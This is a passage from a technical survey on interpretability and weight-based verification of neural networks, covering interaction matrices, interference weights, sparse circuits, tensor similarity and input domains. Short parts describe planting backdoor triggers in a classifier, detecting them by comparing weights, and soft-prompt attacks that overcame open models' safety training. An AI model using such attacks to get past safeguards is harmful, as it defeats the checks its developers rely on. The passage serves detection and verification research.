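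It lowered accuracy significantly more than random rearrangements of the same mask did, even on a model trained with noise, and the errors shifted towards the digit 3. For a model trained without noise, they made a mask by hand that only touched the outer edge of the image, where the eigenvectors had shown the stray pixels. (To find that edge they did use data, since they chose pixels that fewer than 1% of the images use.)

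Each image that the classifier mislabels only after a mask is applied is a counterexample to the claim that small patterns can't change its answer. Failing to find a mask would not have proved that claim, because the method only tries directions derived from a few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

### A negation circuit in a language model

A classifier's ten classes give researchers a list of outputs to analyse, but the middle layers of a language model have no such list, so Pearce and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders* to supply one. These networks rewrite each vector inside the model as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the directions *features* and hope each one stands for a single concept.

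In the fourth layer of their six-layer story model, they found a feature that becomes active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its interaction matrix works like an AND gate, because features for negative sentiment interact strongly with features for negation but neither kind has much effect alone. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which is the pattern of the product x₁·x₂ from the previous section. If only sentiment is present, the positive and negative squares cancel. If negation is present too, the positive square is larger. A prediction from these two eigenvectors alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's true activation when the feature was active, and at 0.76 for large activations. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

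To see whether it was typical, they looked at many features in three models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, the largest with 335 million weights. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. Features with low correlations generally had small activations. These correlations cover only inputs where the feature is active. They are lower when it is inactive, because many small terms dominate, so a prediction that is good at the peaks could still be large on some input where the real feature is inactive. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained.

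The result depends on the dictionary as well as the weights. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, each for twice as long as the last. The average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The interaction matrix is exact for any output direction, but both the choice of directions and the evidence that two eigenvectors are enough came from data.

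### The largest weight from "IN"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, expanded a whole model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a transformer on English text and code. It has one layer, four attention heads, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a *transcoder*, a substitute network that predicts the layer's output through 4,096 features, and then multiplied out the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores.

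The expansion gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Nearly a third are attention scores, because each of the four heads has a score for every pair drawn from 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. The expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly only because the researchers add the transcoder's error back at every token, and no virtual weight describes that error.

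In one worked example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. Yet the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the next-token scores is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This path doesn't involve the transcoder, so an imperfect dictionary can't explain the result. Other paths give equally odd results: the feed-forward layer most strongly raises the score of a token that would complete the word as ACETYLCHOLINATION, and attention raises the score of a lower-case "ely". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that every path scores fairly high.

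Training probably leaves a large weight that is never right because the model lacks room. It has 4,096 tokens, but everything it passes along goes through vectors of 256 numbers. Take a smaller case, with three tokens and vectors of two numbers, where each token should raise its own score and leave the others alone. The best symmetric arrangement points the three vectors 120 degrees apart, so each has an overlap of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two. Ideally the overlaps between different tokens would be 0, but three perpendicular directions don't fit in a plane. Researchers call such weights *interference weights*, meaning virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour on its data.

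In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers, then trained it again from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. We would expect this if interference weights are a by-product of the compression.

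### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how far the model's next-token probabilities move when we remove the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of one output token, it is

½ · w² · average of s²·p(1 − p),

where s is how active the source is (1 or 0 for a current token), p is the probability the model gives the output token, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of training text. The factor p(1 − p) explains why a large weight can be ineffective. Compare one weight whose output token usually has probability 0.5 with another, twice as large, whose output token has probability 0.0001. The larger weight is about 625 times less effective.

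*Helpfulness* is the average change in the model's loss when we remove the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For the same kind of weight, the change at each position is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))),

plus sw if the output token really does come next. For "IN" and "utions" the extra sw never applies, because "utions" never comes next. Since w is positive, what remains is the logarithm of a number below 1, which is negative. Removing the weight therefore improves the model's prediction every time "IN" appears in training. The weight's effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", so the harm is tiny. Sorting by effectiveness moved "T" and "E", both plausible after "IN", into the top two places.

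The largest virtual weights are sometimes a good guide to what a feature does. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they lead to pieces of Chinese characters, but for one that responds to the endings of French words, they lead to Arabic script. For a feature that activates on line breaks in code, the largest weights come from position in the text, but the position signal also arrives through attention with the opposite sign, and the two nearly cancel.

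Effectiveness reliably identifies the most important weights. Within each kind of path, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. In the middle of the effectiveness range, helpful and harmful weights are mixed together. Helpfulness distinguishes them directly, but even for this tiny model the researchers could measure it only on samples, using a billion tokens.

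When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss on held-out text rose by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), from a base of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, which they round to 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, some 17 times as many as the original model has. When they kept only 1%, roughly the original model's size, performance suffered badly. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though for many of them the effect was tiny. They suspect that a better scoring method would not help much, and that a shorter description would need different features.

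In the "IN" example, we can tell from the virtual weight that whenever "IN" is the current token, the direct path raises the score of "utions" by a fixed amount, whatever came before. This follows from the weights alone and holds for every input, but it doesn't imply that the model ever outputs "utions" or that the effect matters. Working that out took half a billion tokens of text, and the ranking could change on different text.

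For the same reason, interference weights can't be removed when the claim is about every input. An average loss increase of 0.01 nats on ordinary text does not limit the increase on an input chosen to activate the removed weights. Olah and colleagues stress that interference weights are real connections in the model, and mention the hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but say this view needs serious scrutiny.

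### Models with almost no weights to read

Another approach is to train the model so that most of its weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, reset all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest *circuit* (set of model parts) that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections.

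Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens and checks whether the average is above a threshold. We can see without running the model that this average shrinks as the input gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

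Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure that the interactions are sparse and free of interference weights.

A small circuit can still misdescribe the model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the circuit search to a nonsense task. The model had to follow "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". A circuit of about 30 parts performed this task with over 95% accuracy.

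Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Many of the 77 circuits that passed the test on mixed names used that rule and failed on same-gender names. Drori attributes these failures to the search method, not sparse training, and adds that fixing the removed parts at their average, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of at zero might have given more faithful circuits.

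Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule, as Python code, that describes those places. One weight, for example, matters when the current token is "import" or "from". A rule passes if putting the weight back only where the rule applies restores at least 75% of the lost performance, putting it back everywhere else restores at most 25%, and the rule applies to at most half of all positions.

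On ten fresh samples of text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. The dense models' rates were higher on a single fresh sample, at 9.0% and 5.0%, but most of those successes did not repeat. Changing which language model wrote the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

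The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and the researchers tested them only on text similar to the text they were derived from. Conclusions about the zero weights are more certain, because a connection with weight zero contributes nothing on any input. About 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero.

An exact formula does not make a model easy to understand. Some researchers recommend *tensor transformers*, whose attention and feed-forward layers are both bilinear, for any interpretability work on models with fewer than a billion weights. One of them says that reverse engineering a language task in such a model is still really hard, as are some toy tasks, and that interpreting one the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights) is still out of reach. The same researcher argues for persisting because these models are the easier case, so anyone who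 can't work out how they solve a task is missing something fundamental and would do better to look for it in a model that linear algebra can handle.

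## Can weights prove that two networks compute the same function?

People who compress, retrain or fine-tune a network often want to know whether the new version still computes the same function. We can ask this without understanding how either version works, and for polynomial networks we can use the weights to answer it for every input.

### Why the obvious comparisons fail

The simplest idea is to compare the weight matrices, usually by *cosine similarity*. This treats each matrix as one long vector, multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

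The toy network with hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs their sum. If we swap the two neurons, the function stays the same, but the rows of the first weight matrix change from (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, −1) and (1, 1). The products of matching entries are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the cosine similarity between the original and swapped matrices is 0. We can also double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it without changing the function, because ReLU(2z) equals 2·ReLU(z).

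Comparing outputs on a dataset avoids this problem, but like any finite test it can miss a backdoor that acts only on inputs unlike the data.

### Tensor similarity for one layer

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a way to compare polynomial networks, such as those built from bilinear layers, using only their weights and ignoring irrelevant differences between them. If a network's outputs have degree n, its weight tensor stores each output as an n-dimensional grid. The entry at (i₁, …, iₙ) is the coefficient of x̃ᵢ₁·x̃ᵢ₂⋯x̃ᵢₙ, where x̃ is the *lifted input*, which is the input x with a constant 1 appended.

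As with interaction matrices, many grids give the same function. We can express x₁x₂ with a single 1 at position (1, 2) or at (2, 1), and these two grids have a cosine similarity of 0, so we have to symmetrise grids before comparing them. For a grid with n directions, we average each entry over all n! orderings of its indices. For example, the term x₁²x₂ becomes ⅓ at each of the positions (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1).

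After this averaging, every polynomial of degree at most n has exactly one symmetric tensor. Two polynomials that agree on every real input must have the same coefficients, and there is only one way to spread a coefficient evenly over its positions. Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity of the two symmetric tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖·‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. A cosine similarity reaches 1 only when one list is a positive multiple of the other. So the similarity is 1 exactly when there is a positive number λ such that p(x) = λq(x) for every x, where p and q are the functions the two networks compute.

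This is a certificate for every input, but a network and a copy with outputs ten times larger also have a similarity of 1. The two always choose the same class, but their softmax probabilities differ. The *tensor distance* ‖A − B‖ can prove that two functions are equal, because it is zero exactly when they are. Its square is ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩. Proving that the distance is exactly zero requires exact arithmetic, since a rounded result can't distinguish equal functions from nearly equal ones.

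### The Gaussian version

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define an inner product that is the average of p(x)·q(x) when the entries of x are independent draws from the standard bell curve. For tensors without constant terms, it is

Σₘ c(n, m)·⟨τᵐA, τᵐB⟩, with c(n, m) = C(n, 2m)²·((2m − 1)!!)²·(n − 2m)!.

C(n, 2m) is the number of ways to choose 2m of the n directions, and (2m − 1)!! is the number of ways to pair them. The operation τᵐ takes m pairs of directions within one tensor and sums the entries where the two positions in each pair are equal. For quadratic functions with symmetric matrices P and Q, the formula reduces to 2⟨P, Q⟩ + tr(P)·tr(Q), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

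The theorem still holds with this inner product, because a polynomial whose average square is zero must be zero everywhere, but the scores below 1 change. For example, x₁² and x₂² have no coefficients in common, so their plain similarity is 0. Under the bell curve, their product averages 1 and the square of each averages 3, so their Gaussian similarity is ⅓.

### Several layers without the full tensor

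The weight tensor of a network with several layers is usually too big to write out, but we can compute inner products from its factors. Dooms and colleagues developed a method for this, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues adapted it to compare two networks.

The method carries a small matrix G from layer to layer. Each entry of G is the inner product between one output of the current layer in the first network and one output of the same layer in the second. It starts as the identity matrix, because both networks receive the same inputs. If a hidden number in a bilinear layer multiplies two sums with weights l and r in the first network, and l′ and r′ in the second, the inner product of the two symmetrised products is

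½·[(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)].

In later layers, lᵀGl′ replaces l·l′, and the other three products change in the same way. Multiplying by each network's output matrix D gives the next G. The sum of the final G's diagonal is the inner product of the two networks.

Symmetrising each layer separately is a shortcut that weakens the theorem. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂². But x₁x₂ shares no terms with x₁² or x₂², so every entry of G is zero after the first layer and the networks get a similarity of 0. For networks with several layers, a score of 1 still proves that the functions match up to a positive factor, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ. The published formulas for bilinear layers also leave out the trace terms, so they compute the plain inner product rather than the Gaussian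 average.

### Four experiments

In their first experiment, on forgetting, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on the house-number digits 0 to 4, then added the remaining digits in stages. After a control stage with all ten digits, they removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. Validation accuracy reached 83–85% at every stage. They compared only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9. In the model trained without 9, this part resembled that of the earlier models that had never seen a 9, and was nearly perpendicular to that of the models that had just learned it. Comparisons of raw weights or output scores showed this pattern much more faintly.

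They also trained a second model from a different random start and computed the change in its tensor when it learned 9. The similarity between this change and the first model fell when 9 was removed and recovered when 9 returned. Comparing raw weight matrices would work poorly here because separately trained networks arrange their hidden units differently.

The second experiment studied *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. A one-layer model learned to add two numbers modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Its accuracy on the other pairs eventually jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity divided the training run into initialisation, memorisation and the final solution, and showed that the weights kept reorganising after the jump.

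For the third experiment, they planted a trigger. In 10% of the training images they put a small black diamond in the upper right corner and changed the label to 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. To measure how sharply each method separated the models from before and after the attack, they subtracted the average similarity across the two groups from the average within them:

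| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity can be computed without the trigger, but it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. It also doesn't show what changed, because the digit-9 score shifted in the forgetting experiment too, when the model was learning ordinary 9s.

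In their last experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved 101 checkpoints of a two-layer attention-only language model as it trained on about 4 billion tokens. Tensor similarity showed distinct phases throughout training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at attributing them to parts of the model.

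### What a score just below 1 can hide

Gaussian similarity is an average over Gaussian inputs, so a large disagreement on rare inputs may hardly affect it. Suppose one network computes the sum of the squares of its 784 inputs, and a second network computes the same sum without x₁². Their Gaussian similarity is about 0.999998, but on the input (10, 0, …, 0) the first outputs 100 and the second outputs 0. For a typical Gaussian input, x₁² is about 1/784 of the full sum, and the chance that it makes up more than half is below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

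Real inputs may also be distributed differently. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer models to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, with the numbers drawn from nine different distributions. For eight of the distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the models' actual outputs was above 0.9. It fell to 0.61 when the last number was always −10. Because that number is almost never the second-largest, many of the weights don't affect the answer but still affect tensor similarity.

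### A worst-case bound from the tensor distance

The weights also support a statement about the worst case. Each output of p − q is the inner product of the tensor A − B with the tensor x̃⊗…⊗x̃, whose entries are all the products of n entries of x̃. The length of that second tensor is ‖x̃‖ⁿ. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so for every x

|p(x) − q(x)| ≤ ‖A − B‖·‖x̃‖ⁿ.

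In the example with the missing x₁², the tensors differ by 1 in a single entry, and there are no constants, so we can use x in place of x̃. The bound on the difference is then ‖x‖², which equals the actual difference at (10, 0, …, 0), a disagreement that was not apparent from the Gaussian score.

The bound gets weaker as the degree grows. If x has length at most 1, then x̃ has length at most √2, so the bound for degree n is 2ⁿᐟ² times the tensor distance. With a tensor distance of 0.001, the bound on the difference is 0.002 at degree 2, 0.016 at degree 8, and 5.8 at degree 25, the degree of the two-layer language model.

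Some of this reflects how fast polynomials can grow, but the tensor distance can also overstate the largest difference. Suppose p − q is x₁⁴ − 6x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴. On vectors of length 1 this never goes beyond ±1. Its symmetric tensor has eight nonzero entries, each 1 or −1, so the bound is √8, or about 2.8. Agrachev, Kozhasov and Uschmajew (2019), in *Chebyshev polynomials and best rank-one approximation ratio*, prove that for polynomials in two variables whose terms all have degree n, the largest possible overstatement is a factor of 2^((n−1)/2):

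| Degree | Largest overstatement, two variables |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 181 |
| 25 | 4,096 |

The largest possible overstatement grows with the number of variables. *Probabilistic bounds on best rank-one approximation ratio* (Kozhasov and Tonelli-Cueto, 2022) gives upper and lower limits on it for any number of variables. At degree 8 with 257 variables, the size of Dooms and colleagues' network, these limits are factors of about 100,000 and 270 million. They apply to the worst-case polynomial, and the overstatement may be much smaller for the difference between two trained networks. Dooms and colleagues can shrink their network while keeping the tensor distance below a chosen limit, but they leave a bound on the resulting loss to future work.

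Computing the tensor distance layer by layer still gives a sound bound, but the bound can be looser. For the two networks that both output x₁²x₂², the layer-by-layer distance is about 0.87, although they compute the same function.

### ReLU networks with different weights

Standard networks have no weight tensor to compare, so researchers ask which changes to the weights leave the function alone. Reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors always does. For networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that apart from such simple changes there is only one other source, the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. It makes these two networks equal on every input, although all the signs inside the ReLUs are reversed:

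ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

If we subtract the second from the first, each pair of ReLUs leaves a linear expression. These expressions add up to −4, which cancels the difference of 4 between the constants.

With more layers, a later ReLU can hide the bend made by an earlier one. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5) are the same function, since both are zero up to x = 1 and equal x − 1 after that. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) describe all the ways different weights can give the same function in networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, except for a negligible set of special weights. Whether the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling, depends only on the signs of the second layer's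 weights and constants. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, their formulas imply that the function determines the weights in this sense for between 99.0% and 99.5% of possible weight settings. They also give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) collects earlier theorems, which covered only networks with certain layer widths. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extend them to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two. Each such architecture has a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling of neurons. They also find networks with no spare neurons whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

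Deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the problem has an efficient algorithm for one hidden layer but is *coNP-complete* for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. Given an input on which the networks differ, we can check it quickly, but an efficient method for confirming equality in every case would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that showing two networks stay within a given distance of each other is also coNP-complete. The efficient algorithm for two hidden layers avoids this difficulty by restricting the first layer's width and excluding special weights.

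Another option is to predict similarity without proving it. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) trains a network to estimate, from weights alone, how similar the internal layers of two models are. Because of the input format, the order of hidden units doesn't affect the prediction. Rescaling the units can still change it, although accuracy stayed fairly stable in tests on image classifiers.

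## Does "every input" mean every token sequence or every vector?

A language model receives tokens from a finite list, and its embedding matrix converts them to vectors. The later layers can compute with any vectors of the right size, including ones that no token produces. "Every input" can therefore mean every token sequence or every sequence of vectors, and a claim can be true for one and false for the other.

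### One formula on four domains

Suppose f(x) = x₁·x₂ and the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the input must be a single token, f is always 0. If the input can be any point (s, 1 − s) on the line segment between the two embeddings, f equals s(1 − s), which has a maximum of ¼ at the midpoint. On the unit disc, which contains all vectors of length at most 1, the maximum is the ½ found earlier from the eigenvalues. On the whole plane, f has no maximum.

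| Domain | Largest value of x₁·x₂ | Where f reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The two tokens | 0 | At both tokens |
| The line between them | ¼ | (½, ½) |
| The unit disc | ½ | (1, 1)/√2 |
| The whole plane | No limit | Nowhere |

The claim "f never exceeds 0.1" is true for the tokens but false on the other three domains. The weaker claim "f never exceeds 0.3" is true for the tokens and on the line.

Each domain in the table contains the ones above it. A claim that holds on a large domain also holds on every smaller one, so a certificate for the disc proves that no token gives more than ½, though this bound is loose. A counterexample on a large domain may lie outside the smaller ones. For example, the input (½, ½) is a counterexample to "f is always 0" on the line, but no token has that embedding.

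### Why not always use tokens?

Tokens are the right domain for most claims about deployed models, because users of a chat service can only send text. But there are usually too many sequences to run them all, since a vocabulary of v tokens gives vᵏ sequences of length k. Gross and colleagues gave their small transformer four integers, which made 16,777,216 possible inputs, because that was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly run every case. A fifth integer would have raised the count to about 1.07 billion.

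There are also more token sequences than texts. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally turns "cat" into one token, but the tokens for "c", "a" and "t" spell the same word. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on text split into single characters. Two families of pretrained models failed to continue it sensibly, scoring at best 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammar, while versions further trained on instructions did much better. So a claim that holds for every text might fail on a token sequence that the tokenizer never produces. This matters if outsiders can submit token numbers directly.

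A continuous domain that contains the tokens makes the mathematics easier because vectors, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. We can therefore follow the slope of f uphill, compute eigenvalues or carry intervals through the layers. But we also have to prove the claim for vectors that no text produces. If the claim fails on one of them, no sound verifier can certify it on the continuous domain, even if it holds for every prompt.

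### Balls and convex hulls

Two common compromises are small balls around real inputs and regions that span several tokens. Small balls are convenient, but they may contain no other token. In the example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0) contains one token, where f is 0, but f reaches about 0.1 elsewhere in the ball. The other token, (0, 1), is 1.41 away, so a certificate for this ball doesn't cover any change of text. Enlarging the ball to include that token raises the maximum of f to about 2.1.

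Real models have the same problem. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) calls full certification over tokens intractable and analyses small changes to the embeddings instead, but acknowledges that changing a token can go beyond the certified radius. An attack that stays within a small radius of the original embeddings may also have no counterpart in text. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), changes to the embeddings substantially altered the model's representations, but replacing each changed embedding with the nearest token generally recovered the original text.

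The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every line segment between two points in the region. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use hulls to cover rewordings of a sentence. For each token, they take the hull of its synonyms' embeddings, then allow any combination of one vector from each hull. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five options for each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions, but 50 embeddings define its hulls.

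How much the hulls overstate the true range depends on the formula. Suppose the input has two tokens with vectors x and y, and the output is x₁·y₂. This is linear in each vector when the other is fixed, so its maximum over the hulls is always reached at a corner, which is a real token sequence. The formula x₁·x₂ multiplies two entries of the same token's vector, and its maximum over the hull can lie between token vectors. Bilinear layers contain such products, so hulls can produce false alarms for them.

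### Why polynomial claims need a bounded domain

Any polynomial that isn't constant grows without limit along some line. So if the outputs of two polynomial networks differ by anything other than a constant, the difference exceeds any fixed tolerance at some vector. We therefore need to limit the claim that they agree to vectors within some radius, and the choice of radius matters a lot. Doubling it multiplies the largest possible value of a degree-8 term by 256, and that of a degree-25 term by about 34 million.

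Normalisation can bound the vectors a component receives. If we divide x by its length before applying f(x) = x₁x₂, the output becomes x₁x₂/(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most ½ for every nonzero vector in the plane. Transformers usually use *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the average of the entries, rescales the vector to length √d, where d is the number of entries, and then applies a learned scale and shift. We can therefore use the weights to compute a ball that contains every vector the next component receives.

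Layer normalisation doesn't bound the whole model, because most transformers also add the unnormalised vector back in. Each component computes g(x) = F(LN(x)) + x, where LN is layer normalisation and F is an attention or feed-forward layer. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that such a g can produce every possible output vector. LN(x) stays in a fixed ball, so the length of F(LN(x)) never exceeds some M. For any target y, the map that sends x to y − F(LN(x)) therefore takes a ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it sends some x to itself. Then x = y − F(LN(x)), so g(x) = y.

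Stacks of these components can also produce every output vector. As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's final layer produces a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. So if some final-layer vector ranks the word w first, the claim "no input makes this model rank w first" is false when the input can be any vector, and safety training can't change that. The claim could still be true for every prompt, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to tokens.

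Restricting the inputs to tokens restores a bound, even for arbitrarily long text. The embeddings of a finite vocabulary fit in a ball, and softmax attention only takes weighted averages, so longer inputs don't push its outputs outside a fixed region. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) uses this argument to prove that, for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, the probability of ending the text is at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step, however long the sequence. This ε may be tiny.

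Polynomial attention can lose this property because it has no softmax to make the weights sum to one. If each of T positions contributes 1, a softmax average is 1, but a plain sum is T. A claim about such a model therefore has to specify a maximum sequence length, unless the layer divides by the number of positions. Longer sequences also make the worst case harder to find.

Rounding also limits how many outputs a model can produce from vector inputs. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) assume that activations stay within a radius r and that the model can't distinguish inputs in the same small cube of side ε. They prove that prompts of m vectors, each with d numbers, can then lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different output sequences. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so most very long sequences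 can't be produced by any prompt of m vectors. This is consistent with Jiang and Haghtalab's result, which assumes exact arithmetic and matches one output vector to each input vector.

A finite count can still be too large to check every case. For inputs the size of the four-integer transformer's, with r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10²⁹⁵ cases, compared with 16.8 million token sequences.

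### Searching over vectors and searching over tokens

Vectors are also much easier to search. Researchers have long optimised images to find what activates a neuron in a vision model, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, explain that the discrete input space had kept the technique from working for language models. They worked around this by searching over token sequences. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, optimised the input vectors directly. This overcame the safety training of open models with far less computation than token search, and recovered facts that supposedly "unlearned" models did not give when asked directly.

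Researchers now use the same technique, called *soft prompting*, for ordinary purposes. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with a language model and a version of it trained further in mathematics. They froze the original and trained 256 input vectors to make it behave like the further-trained version. On 100 held-out questions, the vectors closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, while written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1%. The researchers did not search for the most effective instructions, so a better text prompt may exist.

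*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares learned vectors with automated prompt search on finding objects in specialised images, with ten labelled examples for each domain. With the same frozen model, a handwritten prompt scored 11.3 on a 100-point accuracy scale, the best token search 12.5, and one to three learned vectors 14.2. These were single runs, and results varied by 20–28% between random seeds, so the gap is only suggestive. A text prompt based on the model's own description of what the vectors detect did as well as the best token search, which suggests that words can capture part of what the vectors encode.

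When a search over vectors finds a counterexample, there may still be no prompt that does the same. Replacing each vector with the nearest token doesn't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues found in six models that 84–100% of the trained vectors were still closest to the token they had started from, although in five of the models they had moved far away from it. In the two-token example, a search of the disc returns (1, 1)/√2, which is equally close to both tokens, and f is 0 at both. A failed vector search is more informative about prompts because its domain includes every prompt of the same length, but the search may have missed a counterexample.

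### Do different prompts give different hidden states?

If we analyse an inner layer by itself, its domain is the set of activations that prompts can produce there. Choosing this set rather than all vectors matters as much here as it does at the input. In the earlier stack of two bilinear layers whose combined output is always zero, the second layer's output is nonzero only on vectors outside that set.

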